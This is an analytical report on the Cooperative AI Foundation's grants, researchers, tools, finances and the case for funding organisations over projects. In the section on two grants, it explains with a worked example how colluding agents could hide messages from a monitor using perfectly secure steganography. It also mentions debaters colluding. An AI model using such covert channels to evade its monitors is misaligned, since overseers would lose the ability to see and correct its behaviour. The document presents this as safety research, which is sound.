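A lack of organisations may have kept proposals scarce, because applicants need time, colleagues who will criticise a draft, and a good idea of what the funder wants. A permanent group can provide all of these. It can also resubmit a rejected proposal six months later, whereas someone at the end of a two-year contract may need to find a job first. This could explain why several promising proposals were never resubmitted to CAIF.

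The first group of fellows offers some support for this view. Six of the 16 named a supervisor who has held a CAIF grant. Four of these six fellows belonged to FOCAL or worked with Schroeder de Witt, formerly of FLAIR. CAIF helped set up both laboratories in 2021, and three years later they had helped train a quarter of the first fellows, either directly or through a former member.

However, students in these groups were more likely to hear about the fellowship, and CAIF already knew their supervisors. Some would have studied similar subjects elsewhere. In the second group of fellows, only three of 14 named a supervisor with a CAIF grant. Fourteen fellows are too few to prove much, but this suggests that students without a link to an established group could also enter the field.

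The causation could also run the other way. Multi-agent safety may have had too few experienced researchers to found organisations or write strong proposals. CAIF invited around 30 leading researchers to its 2023 retreat, and 38 people came to the next one. CAIF was trying to bring together the field's leaders and had money to invite more. The retreats didn't include every senior researcher, but even twice as many would have been a small number. Many of the field's senior researchers had professorships or jobs at AI companies that they would have been reluctant to leave for a new charity.

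CAIF also asked senior researchers to review proposals, sit on its committee, advise it and speak at its events, mostly without pay, and it wanted the same people to apply for grants. When advisers weren't available, it had to find substitutes. CAIF was short of technical staff as well, and in December 2024 it expected this to limit its work for at least another six months. It had millions of pounds in reserve, so the shortage was not simply due to a lack of money for salaries.

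Most of the first fellows should finish their doctorates by the end of the decade, and the two explanations predict different results. If a shortage of people limited growth, fundable proposals and new organisations should both increase as the fellows graduate, even if nobody changes how the field is organised. If a shortage of organisations limited it, many graduates will leave the subject for lack of posts, and good proposals will keep coming mainly from places such as Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. CAIF could already test part of this by comparing the scores of applicants from established groups with those of equally experienced applicants from outside them, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

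Both explanations may be partly true. A good laboratory trains people, some of whom start their own, as Schroeder de Witt did after FLAIR. A field with two such laboratories will grow faster than one with none, even if both began with the same number of interested students. In that case, the shortage of people in 2024 partly resulted from how few groups existed in 2020. But this argument applies more to university groups with a permanent professor, two of which CAIF funded at the start, than to independent institutes.

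### The funder's bar and process

A simpler explanation is that CAIF itself limited growth. It introduced the new process to make its decisions faster and more rigorous. In 2023, before that process began, it committed about £1.5 million in grants, excluding the award to Carnegie Mellon, which probably dates from earlier. That is more than twice what it committed to research projects in 2024, and the field had not lost most of its researchers in the meantime.

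The comparison is weaker if CAIF had already reached most of the people who could do this work by 2024. The open call would then have had to rely on those who were left, and the fall in grants would be a sign that people were scarce. In 2023 CAIF funded well-known researchers at places such as Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley, probably the easiest grants to make, and a researcher who had just received USD 500,000 for two years had little reason to apply again in 2024.

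The 2025 changes are a better test, because CAIF altered its process within a few months, while the number of trained researchers can hardly have changed. The number of grants seems to have risen from four or five to six or seven, which suggests that the process was part of the problem. But the new grants seem to have been smaller, and the early-career track let CAIF give weight to an applicant's promise, so the rise does not show that CAIF found many more projects of the kind it had wanted in 2024.

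CAIF's high bar is harder to judge than its process. CAIF could have spent its whole 2024 budget by accepting the next three or four proposals on the list, which would have given the field more projects and more paid researchers. Whether it would also have produced more useful results depends on how good those proposals were. CAIF may have been right to wait, particularly as unspent money remained available for later years. But a strict bar has a drawback in a young field, because people often learn to do good research by first doing weaker research.

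Knowing what happened to the rejected proposals would help settle this. If other funders paid for the best of them and the results were good, CAIF's bar was too high, though the field lost little. The field lost more if the applicants moved to other subjects. An applicant with a promising idea who did not resubmit may have found money elsewhere.

The evidence so far suggests that the immediate limit on CAIF's research grants in 2024 was a shortage of fundable proposals, and that unclear instructions were an important reason for the shortage. A lack of experienced researchers probably explains much of the rest, since it would also explain why CAIF had trouble finding reviewers and staff. There is less direct evidence that a lack of organisations kept proposals scarce.

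Organisations may still have needed more money. CAIF's call was for short research projects, so somebody seeking five years of core funding to found an institute had no obvious reason to apply. The unspent budget shows that CAIF was not short of money for project grants, but not how many people would have applied if it had offered to fund an institution.

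## What lasted after the grants ended

Outsiders can trace what happened after the grant for only a few CAIF-funded projects. Most of these continued in some form, usually because someone else paid for the next stage, but there are too few to say how often work lapsed.

Researchers, tools, lines of work and funders can each continue without the others. A researcher has stayed in the field if they still study interacting AI systems a year or two after their support ended. A tool has lasted if someone still maintains it and people other than its makers use it. A line of work has lasted if later research builds on the first results, whoever does it. A funder has lasted if it keeps making grants after losing a leader or a major donor.

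Only four of the 17 grants published by the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had ended by the end of 2024: those for FLAIR, Akbir Khan's project, the contest at MIT, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes's work at Harvard. CAIF lists eight more as ending in 2025 and the other five in 2026 or 2027. In its 2024 accounts, CAIF promised that its first impact report would begin to track outcomes more systematically. But Tilli described the finished report as focused more on activities, and nobody seems to have published a full follow-up of former grantees.

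The published list also leaves out many of the people whose jobs were at risk. It mostly names the professors who led the projects, and they would have kept their posts anyway. A postdoc whose contract ended with the grant could have left the field without anyone outside the laboratory noticing.

### Where the researchers went

The table covers people whose support from CAIF has ended or was about to end, including some who came through fellowships and training programmes.

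| Researcher | Support from CAIF | Latest known position | Still studying interacting AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Schroeder de Witt | Postdoctoral post at FLAIR, 2021–2023 | Leads the Oxford Witt Lab | Yes |
| Akbir Khan | Grant, 2023 | Anthropic | Partly |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser | Grant, 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jinyeop Song and Zora Che | Places at MATS, 2024–2025 | Still at MATS in July 2025 | Unclear |
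| Aron Vallinder | Fellowship at PIBBSS | Unclear | Unclear |
| Niklas Lauffer | PhD fellowship | About to join Google DeepMind in June 2026 | Probably |

Schroeder de Witt's career is the best argument for project grants. CAIF's grant of about £166,000 supported his first post at FLAIR, and he has since raised over £3.5 million as sole lead researcher, about 21 times as much, according to the University of Oxford's *Christian Schroeder de Witt* profile. Schmidt Sciences' *Christian Schroeder de Witt* page lists Britain's public research funder UKRI, the Royal Academy of Engineering, the Foresight Institute and Open Philanthropy among his backers, but not CAIF, so by then he could fund work on multi-agent security without it.

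Schroeder de Witt still seems to rely on fellowships, which also end. CAIF can take only part of the credit for his staying with the subject, because he had already done important work on multi-agent learning and might well have continued with other funding.

Khan's career is harder to interpret. CAIF gave him £10,000 in 2023, and that October another funder gave him USD 55,000, more than four times as much, for a different project. According to the ARM Fund's *Akbir Khan* page, the money was for computing power to test debate, a method in which AI models argue against each other in front of a judge. The judge can then focus on the few points where the models disagree instead of checking all their reasoning. Khan now works at Anthropic on ways for people to supervise very capable AI systems. According to MATS's *Akbir Khan* profile, he studies these problems mainly in multi-agent learning.

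Debate raises a multi-agent problem, since the method fails if the debaters collude. But much research on debate would fall outside the 2026 joint call, because one overseer runs both debaters and sets the rules, so no two principals have conflicting interests. Khan has continued to work on part of the subject.

Lauffer's move to a company was not necessarily a loss. He can probably work there with models that outsiders can't inspect or retrain, and his employer can put useful results straight into its products. Someone who cares about preventing harm rather than the size of the field might prefer this to another university post. This argument is strongest for researchers who join a team that already studies their subject. Lauffer's doctoral research at Berkeley was on training safe, collaborative agents for open-ended interactions, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*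 (2026), and Google DeepMind has specialists in this area.

The field still loses something when researchers move to a company, since professors train doctoral students and a company may keep results private. Khan had also worked as a grantmaker for CAIF, which was short of experienced reviewers. A move can therefore continue a researcher's work and still be a loss to the field. The best evidence that the work continued would be what these researchers publish a few years later, although that would miss anything the company used but kept private.

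It is unclear where Gerstgrasser went after his grant, or how many of FOCAL's postdocs and students stayed after 2025.

None of the five grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) added to its list in July 2025 went to an earlier grantee, though some of the four it had not yet published may have. If CAIF rarely renewed its grants, researchers had to look elsewhere for further funding. This was possible for Schroeder de Witt, whose work on security and hidden messages interested several funders, but it may have been much harder for someone studying a topic such as how agents form shared intentions.

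Researchers can also leave before a grant ends. CAIF's grant to Mia Taylor for work on spite covers 2025–2026, but she left the Center on Long-Term Risk in August 2025. An institute with other researchers can give such a project to a colleague, though it is unclear whether the center did.

### Scholars at MATS and PIBBSS

CAIF also paid for a few people to join training programmes run by others. One was MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which matches newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. CAIF supported Song and Che there, and both worked with Max Kleiman-Weiner, who is also a CAIF grantee. Tilli and Eddington give USD 34,147 for the two scholars, while the 2024 accounts list £54,544 for MATS. At the end-of-2024 exchange rate of about 1.25 dollars to the pound, the second sum is almost exactly twice the first, so the dollar figure is probably the cost of one scholar.

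PIBBSS looks for parallels between AI and intelligent behaviour in living things and societies. Aron Vallinder, a PIBBSS fellow, studied whether groups of language-model agents develop lasting norms of cooperation in economic games. In one such game, each player can pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player does better by letting the others pay. Vallinder's mentor was Edward Hughes, who co-wrote the 2020 paper that proposed Cooperative AI as a field.

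In July 2025 both MATS scholars were still doing research in an extension of the programme and hoped to publish it. That is a good early result, but it was too soon to tell whether they would make a career in the subject. Song's project measured how much power a single agent has in its surroundings, and he could easily continue it as research on single-agent safety.

These partnerships relied on mentors who already had posts. Schroeder de Witt is also a MATS mentor, according to his MATS profile, so at least one researcher whom CAIF helped to establish now helps newcomers. A programme like MATS can keep recruiting for the field as long as people like him are willing to mentor, even if CAIF has no laboratory of its own.

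### Who maintains the tools

Melting Pot and Concordia both outlasted the contests that CAIF built on them, but Google DeepMind had made both tools before the contests and continued to maintain them. Their survival is better evidence for the value of a company with permanent staff than for the lasting effects of grants.

After the 2023 contest, Google DeepMind added the contest's scenarios and the agents that entrants had to play against to Melting Pot, according to the software's *Releases* page. The results followed a few days later, in July 2024. Anyone can now test a new agent on the same problems and compare its score with the old ones, so a contest that CAIF paid for once can remain useful for years.

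It also took some repair work. A later release, from December 2024 or 2025, corrected a scenario that had used the wrong background agent and deleted a duplicate scenario. Without such corrections, two laboratories could report different scores for the same agent because only one had noticed the mistake. Few project grants pay for this maintenance after the final paper.

Concordia has changed more. It works like a tabletop role-playing game in which a "game master" decides what happens when the characters act. Version 2.0 lets users assemble the game master in the same way as a character, and makes it easier to save a simulation and resume it later. Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets and Joel Leibo, two of the tool's main designers, who had both helped with the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 contest, describe these changes in the foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* (2025).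 With a saved simulation, a safety researcher can return to the moment before a negotiation failed, change one agent and run it again.

The same redesign replaced some of the parts users built their agents from, so entrants from 2024 would probably have had to rewrite some of their code to use the new version. Active maintenance keeps a tool usable, but it can also make earlier work incompatible with the new version unless somebody converts it.

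Version 2.1.0 of Concordia came out on 18 August 2025, according to *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. By 6 March 2026 the tool had reached version 2.4.0, according to Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026). The United Nations University has built a web interface for people who don't write code and made its source code free to reuse, according to its announcement, *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026). The university built the interface for social simulation in general, so much of its use may be unrelated to AI safety.

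GovSim, in which language models share a limited resource, will be a better test of whether work lasts after a grant ends, because it comes from academic researchers. Kleiman-Weiner's CAIF grant for building environments of this kind runs into 2026, so the question of who will maintain them afterwards has hardly arisen. It is unclear whether anyone currently maintains GovSim itself. A simulation can stay in use for some time without repairs, but better language models may preserve the resource nearly every time, and somebody would then have to design harder versions.

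### Two grants and what followed

The work that the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) supported at FLAIR continued in two directions. One was opponent shaping, in which an agent deliberately influences what another learns. CAIF published a blog post about one such method in October 2022. Khan then used a 2023 grant at University College London to test existing methods against new learners and in more complex games, so a second university was working on opponent shaping by the time the FLAIR grant ended.

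The restaurant example shows why opponent shaping both appeals to and worries people who want agents to cooperate. Suppose the assistants meet every evening, and B gradually learns which behaviour gives its user the best results. If B booked everywhere the evening before, A books everywhere. If B booked one table, A books one table with a probability of 80% and books everywhere otherwise. Over many evenings, B's user averages 0.7 if B always books one table, 0.35 if it alternates and 0 if it always books everywhere, so B will tend to learn to book one table. A has then taught B to cooperate, but it has also exploited B, because A's user averages 1.1, which is more than an equal share. Together the two users get 1.8 when they could have had 2.

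Research on learning among agents also continued in Foerster's group. Alistair Letcher, one of his doctoral students, became a Cooperative AI Foundation fellow in 2026 and lists multi-agent learning and game theory among his interests.

Schroeder de Witt moved in the other direction, from studying agents that learn together to studying agents that attack or conspire. He is known for work on perfectly secure steganography, which leaves no statistical trace of the hidden message. Suppose an agent normally opens its messages with one of four greetings, each a quarter of the time. Its accomplice knows a code in which each greeting stands for two binary digits. If the agent encrypts its secret first, so that the digits look random, each greeting still appears a quarter of the time. A monitor that reads every message but lacks the key can only guess whether any of them hides a secret.

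Detection alone cannot stop this kind of collusion. A relay between the agents could stop it by replacing every greeting with a randomly chosen one, but rewording longer messages might also damage their ordinary meaning. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) extends the subject to coordinated swarm attacks and to faults, such as poisoned data, that spread through a network of agents. In his current project for Schmidt Sciences, he is looking for the formal limits of detection and for designs that remain secure even against attacks that cannot be detected.

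The FLAIR grant initially aimed to help agents cooperate, while much of this later research aims to stop them from cooperating in secret. The later research is in the same field and involves one of the same people, but it is not simply the original project under a new funder. The connection is not apparent from the project titles.

The Harvard grant went to a line of work that had already begun. In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) wrote about Stackelberg equilibria, in which one agent, the leader, commits to a strategy and the others choose their best responses. An assistant that promises to book one table whenever the other assistant does the same is a leader. Finding a good promise is hard when the followers are learners, because they have to adapt to each new promise before the leader can tell how well it works.

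CAIF's 2024 grant funded work on better methods of solving this problem and on applications in simulated economies. It probably sped up research that would have continued more slowly without it. As a professor, Parkes could have continued the research without Gerstgrasser, but it is unclear what either of them added to it after the grant. This is a reason not to credit CAIF with everything its grantees later published, or blame it for everything they stopped doing.

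CAIF itself kept working on a problem raised by the contests of 2023 and 2024, and in July 2026 it published *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose a contest ranks two table-booking assistants by who scores higher. They tie if both book one table, and they also tie if both book everywhere. An entrant who expects the other to book one table should book everywhere and win by 2 points. Ranking the assistants this way removes the common interest that the contest was meant to test. A funder with its own staff can return to such a flaw years later, when the researchers who ran a particular contest may have moved on.

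### The donor, the board and the first chief executive

CAIF was more exposed to the loss of a donor than many of its grantees. Donations made up all but £8,165, or 0.3%, of its income in 2024. It also held its reserves in cash that earned no interest. At 4%, its average bank balance of about £3.8 million would have earned roughly £150,000 that year, as much as the minimum reserve it aims to hold and enough to pay for a researcher or two.

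CAIF would not have had to close at once if Macroscopic Ventures had withdrawn. Excluding grants, it spent about £0.7 million in 2024, so its reserves could have covered staff, events and other costs for almost four years, but not if it had also kept making grants at the usual rate. A funder in that position can keep employing its staff while the researchers who rely on it lose their next grant.

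With more donors, the foundation would lose part of its funding more often but would rarely face closure. If, for illustration, each donor has a 10% chance of leaving each year, a foundation with one donor has a 41% chance of losing all its support within five years. With three independent donors of equal size, the chance of losing all of them falls to 7%, although the chance of losing at least one rises to 79%. In practice donors talk to each other and may leave together, so the benefit would be smaller.

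The Center on Long-Term Risk has diversified its funding further. Its institutional donors include Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland, and it also receives support from individuals. The 2026 joint call may have done less for CAIF's own financial security, because money from partners such as Schmidt Sciences can go directly to researchers without paying CAIF's salaries.

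Macroscopic Ventures' four-year commitment included 2024, so it ends in 2027 at the latest. CAIF therefore had good reason to look for other donors when it advertised for its first chief executive in spring 2026.

By then most of the Cooperative AI Foundation's board had changed. Dario Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly had left in 2025. The Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* still listed Eric Horvitz, but a copy of the foundation's register entry shows that he had left by May 2026. Only Gillian Hadfield and Allan Dafoe remained of the five trustees who had served at the beginning of 2025. The three new trustees were Jesse Clifton, Audrey Tang and Thore Graepel.

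Graepel co-wrote two of the papers that launched the field, according to *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025). He also leads a team at Google DeepMind. The company maintains Melting Pot and Concordia, has hired one of CAIF's fellows, and is taking part in the 2026 call, so the field would suffer in several ways at once if it lost interest.

Tang brings a different interest, in how citizens take part in government. As Taiwan's first digital minister, Tang helped build a website for this purpose, and Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees*, expected the experience to help guide CAIF's research. Two of the 11 posts on CAIF's blog between June and mid-September 2026 are about AI for democracy or deliberation. Others discuss incidents and rules for multi-agent systems, so CAIF shows little sign yet of leaving that subject.

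The staff changed as well. David Norman, the managing director, led CAIF jointly with Lewis Hammond, the research director. Norman signed a post as managing director in October 2025, but by May 2026 the website listed him as a former managing director. CAIF still launched its largest call for proposals in June. This is better evidence of durability than the changes on the board, although Hammond stayed throughout.

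The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wanted a chief executive who would broaden its funding and set its direction for the next five years. It warned candidates that its activities, its priorities and even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might have to change. CAIF could therefore become more secure as an organisation while moving away from some of the research it used to support. The salary offered, £90,000 to £140,000, was a quarter to a third or more of its entire 2024 staff bill, so the appointment also increased the core funding it would need.

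CAIF chose Brigit Goebelbecker as its first CEO, and she was due to start in October 2026. She had spent two years working on strategy at the UK's AI Security Institute while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026). Before that, she co-founded a charity and helped to launch a cybersecurity programme in New York worth more than USD 100 million. Her background is in building organisations rather than in research on cooperation between AI systems, which makes sense if CAIF expects Hammond to keep leading the research. Unless Macroscopic Ventures renews its present commitment, she has until the end of 2027 at most to find other donors.

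## Whether organisations would have done better than grants

Longer funding would probably have helped some multi-agent safety researchers do bolder work, but the best evidence for this comes from scientists who stayed at universities. It is much less clear that new organisations would have achieved more than grants of the same total value. The comparison is only fair at equal cost, because an institute with USD 2 million a year will usually produce more than a grant of USD 200,000.

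### What an organisation could add

A professor who wins a grant still has to teach, sit on committees and supervise students on other subjects. An organisation can put several people on one problem full-time for years. This helps most when the parts of a project depend on each other, as in a benchmark that needs new tasks, software and trials with people. But a tenured game theorist can also study bargaining for thirty years, with doctoral students doing much of the full-time work. Postdocs and software engineers have much less security at universities, and an organisation could give them steadier jobs while its money lasted.

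The need for engineering is probably the best reason to want an organisation. Marblestone and Gamick argue in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that universities generally don't provide the engineering teamwork that shared tools and datasets need, and that companies have little reason to give such tools away. Their argument seems to apply to multi-agent safety, since the funders of the 2026 joint call considered the lack of realistic test environments a major bottleneck. Few doctoral students can earn a degree by maintaining someone else's simulation. However, Google DeepMind already maintains Melting Pot and Concordia, so a new team would have had to offer something different, such as tests that need less computing power or that an AI company would rather not publish.

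Permanent staff also remember failed approaches, which published papers rarely describe. But they may keep pursuing their founders' ideas, and in a young field nobody knows which approach will work. If a funder pays for ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance of an important result, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A single team that spent all the money on one approach would need more than a 65% chance of success to do better. But if the problem needs more engineering than a small project can afford, so that each project has only a 2% chance, the chance of at least one success falls to 18%, and one well-equipped team could easily do better. Spreading the money therefore suits bargaining theory, which is cheap to study, better than it suits large simulations.

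An organisation can speak for the field in public. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), with six employees, contributed to the European Union's code of practice and also planned to follow proposed regulation in Britain and America in 2025. A second organisation would have been useful mainly for disagreeing with CAIF, which researchers who hope for its grants may be reluctant to do. Tenured professors can also disagree with CAIF, though they have less time for it.

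Organisations can absorb large sums quickly. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research received USD 1,535,480 in June 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). Eleven months later it received another USD 2,178,700, according to Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* (2024). Together, the two awards are worth almost exactly as much as CAIF's 17 published grants. A funder that struggles to find enough good proposals might well prefer to make two decisions rather than 17.

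Funding a new organisation also concentrates the risk. If one of 17 projects fails, the funder loses a small part of its money, but if a new organisation fails, the funder may lose most of its money and the staff lose their jobs. A new organisation also has overheads that a university already covers.

An organisation might also have struggled to attract game theorists away from university posts. Without them, it might have had excellent engineers but a poor idea of which interactions to test. The game theorists could have advised it part-time, but then the field's most experienced researchers would still have depended on universities.

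### Longer funding in biomedicine

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of paying for American biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, usually appointed scientists for five years and let them change direction. Its first review was lenient, and scientists it dropped received money for two more years. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, typically paid for a defined project over three to five years, and its reviewers often wanted evidence in advance that the project would work.

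Howard Hughes chose outstanding people, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group. They gave the most weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the appointed scientists, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

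By their preferred estimate, an appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and nearly doubled the number of papers among the most-cited 1%. The appointed scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. Their topics were newer, and they moved further from their previous research. These results fit the idea that security encourages people to take risks.

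The appointed scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. Most of CAIF's grants would have ended long before then. Multi-agent research might show results sooner, since running a simulation usually takes less time than breeding mice. But a researcher with two years of funding still has a reason to choose a question that will produce a paper in that time.

In the study, Howard Hughes scientists had generous budgets but did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists who relied on public grants. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a shortage of good ideas could explain this, and that extra money does not so easily explain the change in topics. The appointments were not random, so the selection committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The results may not apply to less exceptional scientists. The programme also relied on detailed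 feedback from eminent reviewers, whom CAIF already had trouble finding.

The Howard Hughes scientists stayed at their universities, where they typically led groups of 10 to 25 people. The closest equivalent in multi-agent safety would have been to give a professor such as Vincent Conitzer or Jakob Foerster flexible funding for ten years. The study is therefore evidence for longer and more flexible funding, but little evidence for independent institutes.

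Scientists can sometimes take risks with project grants too. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied for public money for three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into that project and later shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting techniques. But he said he would have lost his funding without strong results in time.

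### Large gifts to nonprofits

Evidence on core funding comes from *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), a study of the American philanthropist MacKenzie Scott's gifts, which recipients could use however and whenever they chose. The study surveyed the leaders of 813 recipients, 43% of those invited, and compared American recipients' tax filings with those of nonprofits that had similar budgets, subjects and sources of income. The median gift was USD 5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget in the previous year.

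Two years after the gift, the median recipient's spending had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% for similar nonprofits. Recipients also had about twice as many months of spending in reserve. Fewer than 10% of leaders expected a lot of difficulty in paying for what the gift had started. Leaders of the smallest quarter of organisations, with budgets below USD 2.8 million, were no more worried about this than other leaders. CAIF spent about USD 2.2 million in 2024, which would put it in this group.

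Some of the extra growth was almost automatic, because a nonprofit that receives a gift equal to 77% of its annual budget and spends it evenly over five years can increase its annual spending by about 15% without raising more money. The healthy reserves are more informative, because they suggest that most recipients did not hire more people than they could afford to keep. Half of the leaders also said the gift had made fundraising easier. CAIF needed more donors, so easier fundraising might have been as valuable to it as the money.

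The evidence on results is weaker. Almost all leaders thought the gift had strengthened their ability to achieve their mission, but they were not neutral judges, because they were grateful for the money. The study's publisher, the Center for Effective Philanthropy, had itself received USD 10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the research.

Smith Arrillaga and colleagues studied organisations that Scott's advisers had chosen partly for their stable finances and experienced leaders. The median recipient had 50 employees, and only 8% of recipients described themselves as research organisations. The findings support core funding for an established institute such as the Center on Long-Term Risk much more than founding a new one.

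### Organisations built to end

Marblestone and Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 as a nonprofit that starts other nonprofits, called focused research organisations. Each builds a tool or dataset that other scientists need. A typical one has 10 to 30 full-time employees and USD 20–50 million to spend over three to seven years. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* lists seven in operation and three in preparation. One of them develops Lean, software for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Another has described a way to run nearly 30 times as many samples at once when analysing proteins.

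Marblestone and Gamick found recruitment easier than many had expected, although technology companies could outbid them for some senior staff. Management was harder, and some founders struggled to make quick decisions or lead a growing team, so Convergent now advises them to hire people with industry experience early. Targets set years in advance worked badly, and teams now revise their short-term goals several times a year. Raising more money halfway through was especially difficult, so Convergent tries to secure most of the budget at the start.

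These lessons are useful for anyone who wants to start a multi-agent safety organisation, but they are weak evidence that one would have done better than grants. Marblestone and Gamick are judging their own model without a comparison group, and the first organisations are only now reaching their planned end dates. America's National Science Foundation has announced a programme worth up to USD 1 billion for independent research organisations, according to FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, which shows that the idea is influential but not that it works.

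Even at the low end of the typical range, an organisation of this kind would have cost over five times what CAIF committed between 2023 and 2025. A team that writes software could cost much less than one with a biology laboratory, though large tests on advanced AI models are also expensive. Marblestone and Gamick themselves think that most science does not need this model. It might work well for building a shared simulation in which thousands of agents trade and negotiate. A few people with a whiteboard can make progress on a theory of when threats succeed, so the model would not suit that work.

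A focused research organisation would also fail the survival test, because its founders plan from the start to hand over its work, perhaps to a permanent foundation, a government or a company. In this respect it resembles a very large project grant with its own managers. It could build a tool for the field without giving the field a lasting home.

Convergent's experience suggests that people will propose organisations when someone offers to fund them. Its joint call with ARIA attracted nearly 100 applications, from which five founding teams joined a six-month residency to develop their plans. The call covered the use of hardware to govern AI, but also brain interfaces and programmable plants, so the number of applications is a poor guide to how many people would have proposed an organisation for multi-agent safety.

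### What CAIF's unspent money could have bought

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) left enough of its 2024 grant budget unspent to employ roughly seven or eight people for a year. It described its research grants of about £660,000 as less than half of that budget, which was therefore more than £1.32 million. Even if it also spent about £170,000 on the two projects awaiting revision, it had at least £490,000 left. Its six employees cost £381,545, or about £64,000 each.

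That figure is probably too low for a research team. CAIF's other running costs, mainly consultants, travel and computers, came to about £18,000 per employee, excluding events and exchange-rate effects. Adding them raises the cost to £82,000. Experienced researchers would also have wanted higher pay. A salary of £95,000, about what CAIF paid its best-paid employee, would bring the cost to £139,000, assuming the same running costs and CAIF's average rate of payroll tax and pension contributions.

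The amount left over is uncertain too. If CAIF's planned maximum of £1.57 million was all for research grants, about £740,000 remained after the two pending projects. If the £1.57 million also had to cover the fellowships and training programmes, about £370,000 remained. The table shows how many staff-years each amount would have paid for.

| Money left | At £64,000 each | At £82,000 each | At £139,000 each |
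|---|---|---|---|
| £370,000 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| £490,000 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| £740,000 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 5.3 |

None of these figures includes an office or much computing. If each researcher needed another £30,000 a year for computing, £490,000 would pay for 2.9 years of experienced researchers' time instead of 3.5. CAIF's phrase "less than 50%" might also cover the two pending projects, in which case more than £830,000 was left. That reading is less likely, because it would put the budget above the £1.57 million CAIF had planned.

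Six staff-years could mean six people for one year or two people for three. Employing six people at £82,000 each would cost about £490,000 a year, so CAIF would have needed a similar surplus every year to make the team permanent. Its reserves of £2.7 million could have funded the team for five and a half years, but only if CAIF spent them on nothing else. CAIF also could not have known early in 2024 how much money it would have left at the end of the year.

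The same £490,000 would have paid for two more average-sized research grants. University grants may not have been much cheaper per researcher than a team of CAIF's own. FLAIR's grant of about £166,000 supported one postdoctoral post, which cost about £83,000 a year if it lasted two years and used all the money. But the university also supplied a professor and a building, while a new team would have had to pay for its own leader.

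CAIF could probably have hired junior researchers, since its first fellowships had more good applicants than places. Finding someone to lead them would have been harder, because the shortage of senior researchers that limited proposals would also have limited hiring. A team of one experienced leader and four or five junior researchers seems realistic, but a team of eight experienced researchers does not.

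Even a successful team would have added fewer people to the field than it employed, because some of its members would have left a doctorate or another project on the same subject. The gain would have been largest if the team had hired software engineers, or researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else.

### Timaeus as a test

Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in October 2023, is a useful example of what a new AI safety organisation can do. It uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Its researchers hope that the shape of a model's "loss landscape", which describes how the model's errors change as its internal settings change, can help explain what the model has learned. Like game theory, singular learning theory is a technical subject with many of its experts at universities.

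Timaeus began with four people and USD 145,000. About a year later it had eight people, expected to have up to 12 soon, and had around USD 2.5 million for 2025. Timaeus reports that much of its progress was in building its team, collaborations and research infrastructure. Most project grants pay for little of this, because funders expect results on the stated question.

Timaeus also involved academics without employing them. Around the time of its founding, it helped to organise a four-day workshop with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam and a week-long conference in Oxford that brought in academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. Afterwards, it introduced senior researchers to open problems. A multi-agent safety organisation could have done the same with game theorists, so their attachment to universities is only a partial objection to founding one. However, CAIF's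 retreats and summer schools already served some of this purpose.

Timaeus was less secure than its growth suggests. At one point it had only enough money for six months and was trying to extend this to about a year, according to its *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. A postdoc with a two-year contract would have been more secure. The new money was for a series of specific projects, and Timaeus had already received support for its first research in 2023 through Manifund, a fundraising website. Project grants therefore helped build this organisation, so the contrast between funding projects and funding organisations is less sharp than it first appears. It is unclear how much of Timaeus' later funding was unrestricted.

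Interpretability was also a more popular subject than multi-agent safety, with several new organisations in 2023 and 2024, so Timaeus may have found it easier to attract donors and staff. It could study one model at a time, while a multi-agent group often has to pay to run many models together. Timaeus is also an example chosen with hindsight, since organisations that closed after six months are harder to find. Nobody can observe what its founders would have achieved with the same money at a university. More staff and a larger budget show that Timaeus could recruit and raise money, but not that its research was better.

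### Between a short grant and an institute

CAIF could have given researchers more security without founding an organisation. Promising five university researchers USD 200,000 a year each for five years, with the possibility of renewal, would have cost USD 1 million a year. That is about a third of the average annual amount its donor had pledged for the four years starting in 2023 or 2024. At Howard Hughes, reviewers ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. At those rates, about 61% of researchers would keep their support through both reviews, which is considerable security, though not permanent support.

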